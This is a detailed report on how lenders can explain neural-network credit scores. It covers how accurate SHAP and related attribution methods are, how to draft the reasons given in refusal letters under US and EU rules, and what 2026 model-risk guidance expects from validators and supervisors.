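Some disagreement between methods comes from how they divide interactions among variables. In the two-variable example, standard SHAP gave each variable half of the 1.2. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides such joint effects by splitting the path between two applicants into many small steps. On German Credit, this changed the order of the variables in about 12% of cases, but the top-ranked variable was always the same.

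Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a criminal defendant whom boosted trees and a logistic regression both rate as high-risk. SHAP attributes the rating mainly to prior convictions in the trees and to age in the regression. Each explanation is correct for its own model. A lender can lawfully report the reasons from the model it used, but two lenders with equally accurate models could give the same person different reasons.

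### Tests against a known answer

Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong. In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022), Alonso and Carbó, economists at the Bank of Spain, tested explanations on artificial data in which they controlled the importance of every variable. They generated 250 datasets of 50,000 to 150,000 borrowers, with default rates of 3% to 7%. To make a variable less informative, they made its values more alike for defaulters and non-defaulters, or added noise, outliers or missing values.

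They then trained boosted trees and a deep network on each dataset and compared the true ranking of the variables with the rankings from SHAP and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one variable at a time among borrowers and measures how much accuracy the model loses. SHAP came closer to the true ranking, especially for the boosted trees, but its accuracy varied a lot with the dataset and the model.

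SHAP could score badly in this test even if it explained the model accurately, because the true ranking describes the data and the model may have learned something else. The ranking also comes from adding up four dissimilar properties with equal weight. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that the artificial variables were only weakly correlated, which makes the test easier than one on real credit files. The test measures the average importance of variables across all borrowers, whereas a refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision.

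Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation comes closer to that problem. Their variables are correlated, they know the true risk of every applicant, and they look at individual refusals. With the same reference applicants, the fitted model gave a different main reason from the true risk formula for about 7% of refusals. The choice of reference group changed the main reason for 32%. But their model used boosted trees and had an AUC almost equal to the best possible, and a network trained on fewer defaults might do worse.

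*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares several attribution methods on artificial data with known answers and on two real datasets, one of them on credit. No method was best in every case. The paper recommends choosing a method by its measured accuracy on data similar to one's own, not by its reputation.

### The FinRegLab evaluation

The most thorough test on real lending data is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by Blattner and Spiess, two Stanford researchers working with the US non-profit FinRegLab. Using credit bureau records on a representative sample of Americans from 2009 to 2017, they trained a logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted trees and a large network with hundreds of variables. Seven companies then explained these models with their own tools, and the researchers added SHAP, LIME and permutation importance.

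They could not know the true reasons for a refusal, so they tested how the named variables related to the model's output. In one test they checked whether the model also tended to refuse other applicants with similar values on those variables. In another they improved the named variables and measured how far the PD fell, compared with improving variables picked at random or variables closely correlated with the named ones.

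Some tools did well on both tests, for both simple and complex models, while others did no better than random variables. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models, so the choice of tool matters most for lenders with large networks. The published results don't identify which company made which tool, so a lender can't use them to pick a vendor.

The accurate tools also tended to agree with one another, especially once the researchers grouped related variables. A large model may include 30-day, 60-day and 90-day mortgage delinquencies as separate variables, and two good tools may pick different ones. If the tools reported by group, both would identify mortgage delinquency.

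Even with the best tools, changing only the few variables named in an explanation was unlikely to turn a refusal into an approval within a year. Improving whole groups of related variables was a plausible way to do so. This suggests that a short list of accurate reasons can still be poor advice for applicants who want to know what to do next.

The data provider masked the names of some variables, so the study did not translate variables into the wording of a notice. The models were also simpler than a lender's finished product. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examines the usefulness of explanations using 3,735 recorded interactions between people and AI systems. It reports systematic differences in sparsity and faithfulness between versions of Shapley values, so a lender that chooses SHAP must still decide which version to use.

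### The limits of any ranking

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if variables are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose card balance and utilisation rise and fall almost together. One training run may put most of the weight on balance and another on utilisation, with nearly identical PDs. A ranking that is faithful to each model will therefore change from run to run, and keeping it fixed would make it wrong about some of the models. Leaving the two variables unranked avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete.

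In practice, the problem is narrower than the theorem might suggest, because it requires variables that are both highly correlated and about equally important. The paper trained 25 boosted-tree models on artificial credit data in which income and debt-to-income had a correlation of 0.99, and their order of importance flipped 8% of the time. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98, but their order never changed because one was clearly more important. The paper found no unstable pairs in data on 32,581 real Lending Club loans.

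*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that SHAP can mislead even about a single fixed model. It collects cases in which a variable that matters to the prediction gets a SHAP value of zero. This happens in the two-variable model for someone with u = 1 and a debt-to-income ratio 2.67 standard deviations below average. Utilisation adds 0.8 to the logit if SHAP counts it first and subtracts 0.8 if it counts it last, so its SHAP value is zero, although high card use lowers this person's own score by 0.8. The paper calls for reassessing the conclusions of the many studies that rely on SHAP. This seems too sweeping for refusals, because monotonicity constraints rule out this kind of sign change, but it is a good reason to check SHAP values on any model without such constraints.

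### What careful use can fix

Exact calculation removes sampling noise, and the TreeSHAP algorithm does it quickly for trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a short checklist for reporting attributions and fills it in for a credit model with 14 variables. The completed checklist states that TreeSHAP gave exact values, that the reference was a sample of 1,000 training records, and that the values understate the joint effect of income and debt-to-income because the two have a correlation of 0.71.

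TreeSHAP doesn't work on neural networks, but a lender can get exact Shapley values for a network by grouping its variables. Sudjianto and Burakov use six groups, which takes 64 evaluations per reference applicant for any kind of model. Grouping also deals with most of the disagreement that Blattner and Spiess found and with many of the ties behind the impossibility theorem. But it makes explanations less precise, because a contribution of 1.14 from "card debt" doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

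Fixing the reference applicants for the life of the model makes explanations repeatable, so two applicants with the same data get the same reasons. The choice of reference applicants is still just as arbitrary, so a lender needs to justify it in writing, preferably before seeing which reasons it produces.

Running LIME or sampled SHAP many times on one model and averaging the results only reduces noise. *The Attribution Impossibility* instead recommends training many models and averaging their attributions. The average is more stable, but it doesn't describe any model the lender used. A lender can solve this by using the average of the models' logits as its score. If each model's SHAP values are calculated on the logit with the same references, their average gives the SHAP values of that score, so the explanation is exact for the model that made the decision.

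### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

Even an exact explanation describes only what the model did. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König ask whether a refused applicant could use such an explanation to have the decision overturned. They prove that LIME, counterfactuals and a related method called Anchors can at best reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's data.

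In the two-variable model, an applicant with u = 0.51 and d = 2 has a PD of 12.1%, just above the cut-off, and is refused. With u = 0.50, the PD is 11.9%, and the lender approves. If people this similar deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. In the same way, if lower income improves the score in a LIME explanation that fits the model closely enough, the model's PD must be wrong for someone nearby, though the refusal may still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues think Shapley values calculated from counterfactuals are weaker still, because they rely on predictions for hybrid people far from the applicant.

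They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times with different random starts, and 70 versions refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Either 30 or 70 versions are wrong, depending on the applicant's true risk, so a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This bound doesn't apply to the particular refusal, because whether that was wrong depends on the unknown true risk. Still, such a split is a good reason for a loan officer to review the decision.

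Evidence from outside the model, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, can also overturn a decision. The simplest ground for overturning one is wrong data. SHAP does not show whether a figure is wrong, so the applicant needs access to the data itself, which Colorado's law will require. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let applicants enter corrected values and see what the model returns. If the refused applicant's debt-to-income ratio is really one standard deviation above average rather than two, the model would return a PD of 10.9%, and the lender should have approved the loan.

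## Writing the reasons for a refusal

The refused applicant in the two-variable example has card utilisation one standard deviation above average, a debt-to-income ratio two above, and a PD of 27%. A US lender has 30 days to explain the refusal in a few phrases, which the model doesn't supply. The lender still has to decide whom to compare the applicant with, how many reasons to give, and how to describe a joint effect of two variables.

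### From score to letter

Nair and colleagues set out the core of a procedure for this, and their employer, Wells Fargo, later filed a patent application for it. With the steps that Regulation B makes necessary at either end, it looks like this:

1. Check that the score caused the refusal. If an automatic rule did, such as one against bankruptcies, the letter must name that factor.
2. Choose the applicants who will serve as the reference.
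3. Treat variables that measure the same thing as one factor.
4. Divide the gap in logit between the applicant and the reference among these factors, using the full model.
5. Rank the factors and keep the largest.
6. Word each one so that it describes what the model scored.
7. Compare the reasons with the applicant's file, then rescore the application with the named factors improved.

For step 2, the CFPB commentary accepts either people who only just passed or everyone who applied.

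Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing applicants with people near the pass mark. The letter has to explain why the lender refused instead of approving, and it is partly meant to teach applicants where they fell short, which a comparison with someone near the pass mark does better than one with an excellent customer. Nair and colleagues allow this choice, but their illustration uses a profile at the 75th percentile of every variable, which has a PD of 1.6%, while the lender approves anyone with a PD up to 25%.

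Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) are warier, pointing out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the law never properly defines a principal reason, so a formula for finding one suggests more precision than the law provides. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the law leaves gaps, but think the purpose of the notice can fill some of them. They argue that this purpose supports a reference point near the pass mark but doesn't settle how to treat interactions.

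Near the pass mark, a lender should compare the applicant with real people and average the results, because an averaged profile can be badly misleading when the model contains interactions. For example, a person with u = 2 and d = 0.2 has a PD of 11.3%, and another with u = 0 and d = 3.8 has a PD of 10.9%, so both narrowly pass the 12% cut-off. Their average, u = 1 and d = 2, is exactly the refused applicant's profile, so comparing the applicant with it shows no gap and gives no reasons for the refusal.

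The commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, but the lender must give every principal reason, even if there are more than four. If a score puts an application in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages, and the advice to give no more than four applies to the combined total.

### Why grouping comes before ranking

Nair and colleagues fitted a network to simulated credit-card data with ten variables. One of their refused applicants had a PD of 86%. When they treated each variable separately, the largest shares of the gap were accounts 30 days late (31%), the amount past due (29%), length of credit history (27%) and a second count of late accounts (17%). Three of these four reasons are about late payment. When they treated the late-payment variables as one factor, it accounted for 76% of the gap and credit history for 30%, with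 small negative shares elsewhere, so two reasons were enough to explain the refusal.

Variables have to be grouped before their contributions are calculated. The joint contribution of the late-payment variables was 4.48, while their separate contributions add up to 4.55, and the contribution of credit history changed from 1.57 to 1.79. These differences are small, but they could change the order of two reasons of similar size.

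### A letter that the coefficients get wrong

If the lender's model is semi-structured and the interaction 0.6ud is in the neural residual, the coefficients can't explain the refusal. On their own they give a PD of 10%, at which the lender would have approved the loan.

With only two variables, a letter would name both whatever the method, and the mistake would stay hidden. So give the applicant a fuller file. Compared with a typical marginal approval (u = 0.5, d = 1.5, PD 8.3%), they also have a short credit history, several recent credit inquiries and one late payment, and a long spell with one employer that exactly cancels those three. The PD is still 27%. These are the contributions to the gap in logit:

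| Factor | Coefficients only | Residual shared between its inputs | Combination listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 0.40 | 0.925 | 0.40 |
| Debt-to-income | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Utilisation and debt-to-income together | – | – | 0.75 |
| Short credit history | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recent inquiries | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Late payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Long employment | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 |
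| Total gap | 0.65 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

A lender that takes its three reasons from the coefficients would write "length of credit history, recent inquiries, late payment". All three counted against the applicant, but the letter omits utilisation, the only factor that could have changed the decision by itself. If utilisation alone moves to the level of the marginal approval, the PD falls to 11.9% and the lender approves. If any one of the other four factors moves to its marginal-approval level instead, the PD stays above 15% and the lender still refuses.

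### Three ways to deal with the residual

**Share it.** The middle column divides the residual's 0.75 between utilisation and debt-to-income by Shapley's rule. For a product of two variables, each gets its own distance from the reference multiplied by the average level of the other:

utilisation: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) × (2 + 1.5)/2 = 0.525

debt-to-income: 0.6 × (2 − 1.5) × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.225

Adding the coefficient terms gives 0.925 and 0.475. For a real network, the lender runs the Shapley calculation only on the residual, because the structured part is already a sum. This works for any residual with named inputs, and the results fit the commentary's description of a score for each factor.

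Splitting an interaction's effect between its factors can also keep an important reason out of the letter. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the logit only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and inquiries 2.5. Shapley's rule assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would remove the full 4. If the credit bureau had reported utilisation wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone doesn't solve the problem in general. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, improving one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is counted as a cause.

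One remedy is to name the combination. The last column ranks the pair first, at 0.75, so the reason might read "high card balances together with high debt payments relative to income". The commentary doesn't mention interactions, but the model scored both factors. The statute's legislative history, as quoted by Consumer Compliance Outlook, also gives an "already over-extended financial situation" as an example of a useful reason, and that is a judgement about several facts at once. This remedy suits the example best, but it works only if a pair or small group of variables can account for the residual, because no phrase will cover fifteen of them. The lender can test for this by setting the group to the reference values and checking whether most of the residual's gap disappears.

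The lender can cap the residual so that it seldom reverses a decision. The structured part leaves this applicant 0.2 short of the cut-off on the logit scale, so with a cap of 0.2 in either direction they would pass, with a PD of 11.9%. The network could then change the decision only for people whose structured PD is between about 10% and 14%, a group small enough for loan officers to review.

The cap costs money. A lender that earns 6 on a repaid loan of 100 and loses 60 on a default would expect to lose about 12 on this loan, if the full model's 27% default probability is right. The cap also reduces accuracy where the network helps most. On the Taiwan card data, the residual in Medina-Olivares and colleagues' model carried nearly half the variation in the logit, so a tight cap would remove much of the gain over logistic regression. A cap also does not guarantee the right order of reasons,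 since even a small residual can cancel one coefficient's contribution and add to another's.

When a residual has named inputs, a sensible lender would share it among them by default and name the pair when one pair dominates. The cap makes more sense for limiting how strange the model can become than for producing reasons.

### Wording the reasons and checking the file

A US refusal letter can be short, but it still has to give a specific reason in place of a grouped factor. Sudjianto and Burakov examine a simulated refusal in which comparison with similar people who passed makes card debt the main reason, and card debt covers balance, limit and utilisation. The applicant owed $16,229 with a limit of $30,809, while the comparison group owed $8,089 on average with a limit of $29,493. Since the limits are similar and the applicant's balance is about double, the letter should cite the balance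 relative to the limit and should not cite the limit itself as a reason.

The same applicant's case shows why someone should read the file before the letter goes out. Their oldest account was more than 24 years old, while the average was under seven years in a broad sample of people who narrowly passed. Yet compared with that sample, file age contributed 0.40 towards the refusal, the second-largest amount. An automatically written letter would give the length of their credit history as a reason for the refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov built this oddity into the simulation by making young files less risky at high utilisation.

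The lender can't delete such a reason, however odd it looks. The lender should fix the problem before the model goes live by constraining the direction of each effect, which Nair and colleagues consider a general requirement for credit models. In their simulation, the constrained network had a test AUC of 0.797, against 0.787 for the unconstrained one.

Nair and colleagues also want scores to change smoothly, which counts against scorecards. On the hand-built scorecard of Poretschkin and Naeven, moving from just under to just over 60% utilisation lowers the score by 15 points and multiplies the predicted odds of default by about 1.7. Giving "utilisation" as the reason to someone at 61% would be accurate but hard to defend.

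### Do reasons help the people who receive them?

Acting on an accurate reason for a refusal may not get the applicant accepted. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for US public housing fails under two rules, one on assets and one on owning a home. A language model tells them only that their assets are over the limit. The family could reduce their assets, reapply and be refused again because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems studied, none of them in lending, acting on one correct reason was almost never enough where several rules applied. Checking whether the stated reason was correct did no better than chance at detecting this problem.

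In a credit score, a large improvement in one factor can make up for a weakness in another. The fixed rules that lenders apply alongside the score don't allow this, so an applicant who fails both a bankruptcy rule and the score needs to be told about both. In Arunkumar V's tests, asking the model to list every rule that applied helped, and lenders could easily do the same.

Advice about what to change can stop being valid as an applicant's circumstances change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who acts on a counterfactual explanation, assuming it will still hold when she is two years older. For the model in question, it doesn't. Something similar could happen to the refused applicant here. If they are told to reduce utilisation to half a standard deviation above average and do so, but their debt-to-income ratio meanwhile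 rises from 2 to 2.1, their PD will be 12.8% and the lender will refuse them again. A target of 0.3 would have left room for that rise, so a careful lender would set a target with some slack and say how long it expects the advice to hold.

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs different information from one who wants to qualify next time. If changing only a protected characteristic would have reversed the refusal, that is strong evidence of unlawful treatment, but it doesn't help the applicant qualify. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* concludes that a single counterfactual can't serve both purposes. It adds that the number of explanations needed for a challenge grows exponentially with the number of characteristics that ought not to count. With four, there are 15 combinations to test, which is too many for a refusal letter, but a validator could test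 them across the whole portfolio.

The best experimental evidence on understanding comes from the UK. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the Financial Conduct Authority, showed 8,860 adults five invented credit applications with the algorithm's decisions. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for right answers. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, others because its logic was faulty. Each participant saw one of four explanations:

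- an overview of all the data available to the algorithm
- the variables that mattered
- a mixture of the two
- the mixture plus the exact rule

The data overview worked best on average. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but made worse judgements. The overview helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but it made them worse at spotting a wrong entry. Belton and colleagues suggest that more information gives people more to search through, and that seeing the rule leads them to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether it made sense.

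The participants were judging invented people under a simplified algorithm, and someone who has been refused a loan will read their own file more carefully. Even so, the result weakens the argument that publishing coefficients gives applicants a fair chance to object. It is also relevant to Colorado's duty to show the data. An applicant could miss the one wrong figure in a long list, and a lender could reduce that risk by marking the entries that most affected the decision.

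Experts don't find the usual charts much easier. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study of what the GDPR requires of explanations, participants called a SHAP plot "somewhat useful", "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". Some thought it might mislead. One preferred written text to plots. Another defended such explanations because customers would know where to ask further questions and could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation.

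Together with the proof by Freiesleben and colleagues that common explanation methods can't show a particular refusal to be wrong, this makes a fair case that a technical explanation alone doesn't fulfil the purpose of a right to explanation. Lenders still need the calculation, because they can't write an accurate letter without working out the contributions. Much of the criticism concerns what happens to the numbers afterwards, and most of it can be dealt with by plain wording, access to the data and a person who can reconsider the case. Regulation B also requires less than the critics want. Lenders must give the actual principal reasons, and a short list can do that even when it makes poor advice.

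### How the methods measure up

| Method | US notice of reasons | European explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or additive model | Meets it directly | Meets it once the lender puts the points or curves into words |
| Additive model with a few interactions | Meets it if the lender fixes a rule for shared effects | Meets it if the text describes the combination |
| Semi-structured model, coefficients only | Fails when the residual changes the decision or the order of reasons | Fails in the same cases |
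| Semi-structured model, residual shared or named | Meets it if the residual's inputs have names | Meets it with a rescored example of what would change the result |
| Unrestricted network with exact Shapley values | Meets it with fixed references and grouped variables | Incomplete without words on how the factors affected the result |
| LIME or a surrogate model | Risky, because it describes an approximation | Risky for the same reason |
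| Counterfactual alone | Can leave out a principal reason | Closest to what the Court of Justice suggested |

The entry for LIME and surrogates follows *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), which interprets the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular as saying that a broad class of post-hoc methods may be non-compliant because they rely on approximations. This objection is weaker for exact Shapley values, which are computed from the model itself, although the choice of reference used to compute them can still be challenged.

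The hardest case is a residual that takes text or raw transactions as input, because dividing it among thousands of entries produces no reason that a person could recognise. Even if the lender lets such a residual only lower the PD, it can still count against an applicant under the commentary's methods. If transactions take 0.5 off the average applicant's logit and nothing off this applicant's, then this applicant fell below the average on transactions, which may be a principal reason for the refusal.

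It is safer for the network to refer an application to a loan officer than to refuse it. When an applicant passes the score but an officer refuses them, the reasons under the commentary come from what the officer reviewed. In the simulated population of the two-variable example, the full model and its structured part disagree on about 400 of every 10,000 applicants at the 12% cut-off, which a credit department could handle. The officer has to find a reason in the file or approve the loan. If officers refuse nearly everyone the network flags, the network is making the decisions again, and the letters no longer give the real reasons.

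## Getting the model through validation and supervision

A lender also has to satisfy its validators and supervisors, who care less about a single applicant than about whether the model will still work next year on people unlike those it was trained on.

### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. Model risk is the potential for losses from decisions based on a model's output. The old and new guidance are known by their letter numbers, SR 11-7 and SR 26-2.

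The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models. It covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to act on their own), so it applies to both a logistic regression and a neural network that predicts default. If a language model reads the text of an application and passes its output to the credit network, the guidance still covers the network but probably not the language model. A bank could therefore validate the network under the guidance and apply only its own rules to the language model.

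Validators have to assess whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense, which the agencies call conceptual soundness. They also compare its predictions with whether borrowers repaid, and monitor the model as applicants and the economy change. They need enough expertise and independence to criticise the model, and enough influence in the bank to get it changed.

Conceptual soundness is the hard part of validating a network, because its weights have no underlying theory to evaluate. The agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. The guidance doesn't mention interpretability anywhere else and doesn't use the word "explainability", so a bank could make a case for an unrestricted network largely by comparing it with other models.

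Benchmarking alone, however, is weak evidence that a model is sound. Medina-Olivares and colleagues compared FINDR with CatBoost and found that they usually performed about equally well. But two accurate models can learn the same spurious pattern in the data, such as a misleading effect of having a second debtor on a loan. A semi-structured model gives validators a list of coefficients in which they might spot such an effect, unless it is in the neural residual.

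The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. No rule requires a US bank to retrain its network from another random start, but a bank that gives applicants the wrong reasons for refusing them credit violates Regulation B.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issued the new guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining national banks' credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance. The new guidance doesn't mention credit scoring. The OCC promised in the same bulletin to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI.

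### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of "super intelligence", with credit decisions first on its list of examples. Following an executive order, the OCC uses this term for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term includes a small network that scores card applications.

The framework adds little for such a network. A footnote refers readers back to the April principles for models that are neither generative nor agentic, and describes the new document as more applicable to generative and agentic models. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC sets no new expectations for banks and doesn't expect them to assess themselves against the framework.

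Still, it gives a lender some idea of what an examiner may ask about. Risk depends on the consequences of a failure, how much the bank lets the system decide and how closely people oversee it, rather than on technical sophistication. By that standard, a plain scorecard that refuses applicants automatically could be riskier than a network that only refers them to a loan officer. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when classifying a system. The summary also notes that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain but does not change the bank's legal duties.

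Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework is far too weak. Its staff argue that it ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it lets banks decide how AI affects fair lending, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). They also complain that it omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. Morrison Foerster's summary does include a section on boards, but most of what it describes is optional.

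In its August response to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Better Markets (2026) proposed that lenders should have to show, before using an AI system, that it can give specific and accurate reasons for each refusal. Regulation B already requires these reasons, but without such a check a lender may discover only after refusing people that it can't supply them. Better Markets also wants regulators to bring generative and agentic AI back into the model-risk guidance. That would make little difference to an ordinary neural credit score, which the guidance already covers.

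Better Markets' best evidence is about discrimination. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the Massachusetts attorney general, who had found that its AI underwriting model produced discriminatory outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. On a scorecard, that variable would have its own line, which a validator could question, but a network can combine it with many others, and its remaining coefficient after orthogonalisation may be small.

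### Permission before use in Europe

European banks face a stricter test if they use the model to calculate capital. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank can use its own estimates of default probability to work out how much capital it must hold against its loans, but only with its supervisor's permission. EU law requires these estimates to be plausible and intuitive, and the bank's ratings must play an essential role in its credit approvals. A bank that approved loans with a network but calculated capital with a scorecard would have to document and justify the difference.

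The European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common rules for EU banks, published a discussion paper on machine learning in these models in 2021 and a follow-up report in 2023. It recommends that banks measure how each variable affects the output with the others held constant, how much each variable contributes overall and whether the relationship makes economic sense. It also recommends that they avoid unnecessary complexity, such as using unstructured data where conventional data would do.

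A bank can't answer the EBA's first question with the coefficients of a semi-structured model alone. In the two-variable model, the effect of card utilisation depends on debt-to-income, so no single coefficient can give it. The bank should therefore submit both the coefficients and the effects calculated from the full model.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro-area banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The ECB expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable, and their performance must justify their complexity. FINDR would have difficulty meeting the second condition on the datasets where it barely beat logistic regression. Even on the Taiwan card data, a supervisor could ask how much of its gain a good scorecard would also achieve.

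The EU capital rules also make frequent retraining difficult. Material changes to an approved model need the supervisor's permission, and retraining changes the PDs, so it may require a new application. Recomputing the projection on newer applicants does not change any PD, so it should not need new permission.

According to the AI Act's preamble, systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, but those that calculate banks' capital requirements should not. A bank that uses one network for both purposes has to satisfy both the capital rules and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

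### Should supervisors accept less explanation?

In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that strict explainability requirements are workable for complex models. The views are their own and not those of the Bank for International Settlements. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* summarises their objections to existing explanation methods. Explanations can misrepresent the model, change sharply after small changes in the data and fail to hold for a wider population, and there is no true explanation to check them against.

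They propose that regulators accept less explainability in exchange for better performance, provided that banks manage the risks. For capital models, they suggest limiting complex AI to certain types of exposure or setting a floor on the capital requirements the model produces. A floor protects depositors if the model's PDs are too low, but it does nothing for an applicant whose PD is too high, so the argument can't simply carry over to lending decisions.

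Orthogonalisation only partly overcomes the objection about ground truth. For a given model and set of applicants, the projection has one correct answer, which anyone with the data can recompute. But the neural residual still needs its own explanation, with all the problems that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe.

Singapore has taken a broader approach than the United States. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, with requirements in proportion to an institution's size and the risk of its systems. The proposed guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents, and explainability is one of their controls. If a lender's credit network relied on a language model, one set of expectations would have applied to the whole score.

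### What lenders report doing

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 UK financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% already used AI. The most common explanation methods were feature importance, which ranks variables by their influence on a model, and Shapley values. 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because they bought models from other companies, while 34% claimed a complete understanding. The sample included insurers and investment firms, so these figures describe AI in finance generally, not credit scoring specifically.

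The EBA's evidence is more relevant but more limited. Banks that responded to its consultation on capital models reported using machine learning mainly to estimate PDs, and Shapley values were their most common tool for explaining them. Only firms with an interest in the topic are likely to reply to such a consultation. Banks at the ECB's 2025 workshops also mostly used decision trees for credit scoring.

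FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) draws on discussions with US banks in a working group under an OCC programme, but does not report how many use each method. Smaller and mid-sized banks have been slower to adopt machine learning, partly because they are unsure what regulators expect. FinRegLab advises lenders to test whether an explanation method is reliable for their own model and to watch for changes in applicants and the economy.

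Some banks start with a "second look", in which a machine-learning model reviews only the applications that the traditional model declined. Validators have good reason to like this arrangement, because the new model can't refuse anyone the old one would have accepted, and the bank gets repayment data from some applicants it would previously have declined.

None of this shows how many lenders use a neural network to decide applications, or how many of those networks would pass a thorough validation. Supervisors seldom publish what they find in individual models.

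### Five checks for an orthogonalised model

The usual validation covers data quality, accuracy on later loans and comparison with simpler models. A semi-structured model needs some further checks, because the bank relies on the division between the two parts as well as on the PDs:

1. Retrain the model from other random starts, and project every version on the same applicants.
2. Recompute the projection on recent applicants, including those the lender refused.
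3. Test whether the stored structured part and neural residual are still uncorrelated among them.
4. Estimate standard errors for the coefficients that allow for the network's own uncertainty.
5. Decide before launch which changes will lead to new documentation, recalibration or retraining.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues have done most of the first check with their ten random starts per dataset, and plotted the coefficients from every run for two datasets. On the Taiwan data, the standard deviation across runs was 0.002 for the AUC and 0.008 for the structured share. On Give Me Some Credit, they were 0.003 and 0.034. The structured share therefore varied more than the AUC did, but not by much.

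Those ten runs probably understate the uncertainty. The results for logistic regression have no spread, which suggests that every run used the same split of the data. If so, the variation comes only from training and not from which borrowers were in the sample. A lender should also count how many refusals, and how many first reasons for refusal, change from one run to the next, because small changes in the coefficients can alter decisions near the cut-off.

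The second and third checks are easiest to follow in the two-variable model. Suppose utilisation and debt-to-income were uncorrelated when the lender carried out the projection, so that the structured part is −4 + 0.8u + 0.5d and the neural residual is 0.6ud. A year later, the average applicant's debt-to-income ratio has risen by half a standard deviation, and nothing else has changed. Recomputing the projection gives

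logit = −4 + 1.1u + 0.5d + 0.6u(d − 0.5)

Every PD is the same as before, but the utilisation coefficient has risen from 0.8 to 1.1. For the refused applicant with u = 1 and d = 2, the structured part alone used to give a PD of 10%, which meant approval at the 12% cut-off. It now gives 13%, which means refusal.

Lenders often monitor drift with the population stability index. They divide a variable into ranges and add up, over all the ranges,

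(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, a value above 0.25 signals a large shift. In the example, the index is just under 0.25 for debt-to-income and zero for utilisation, yet the utilisation coefficient has changed. A validator who checked the variables one at a time would see nothing wrong with utilisation and might not think to update its coefficient.

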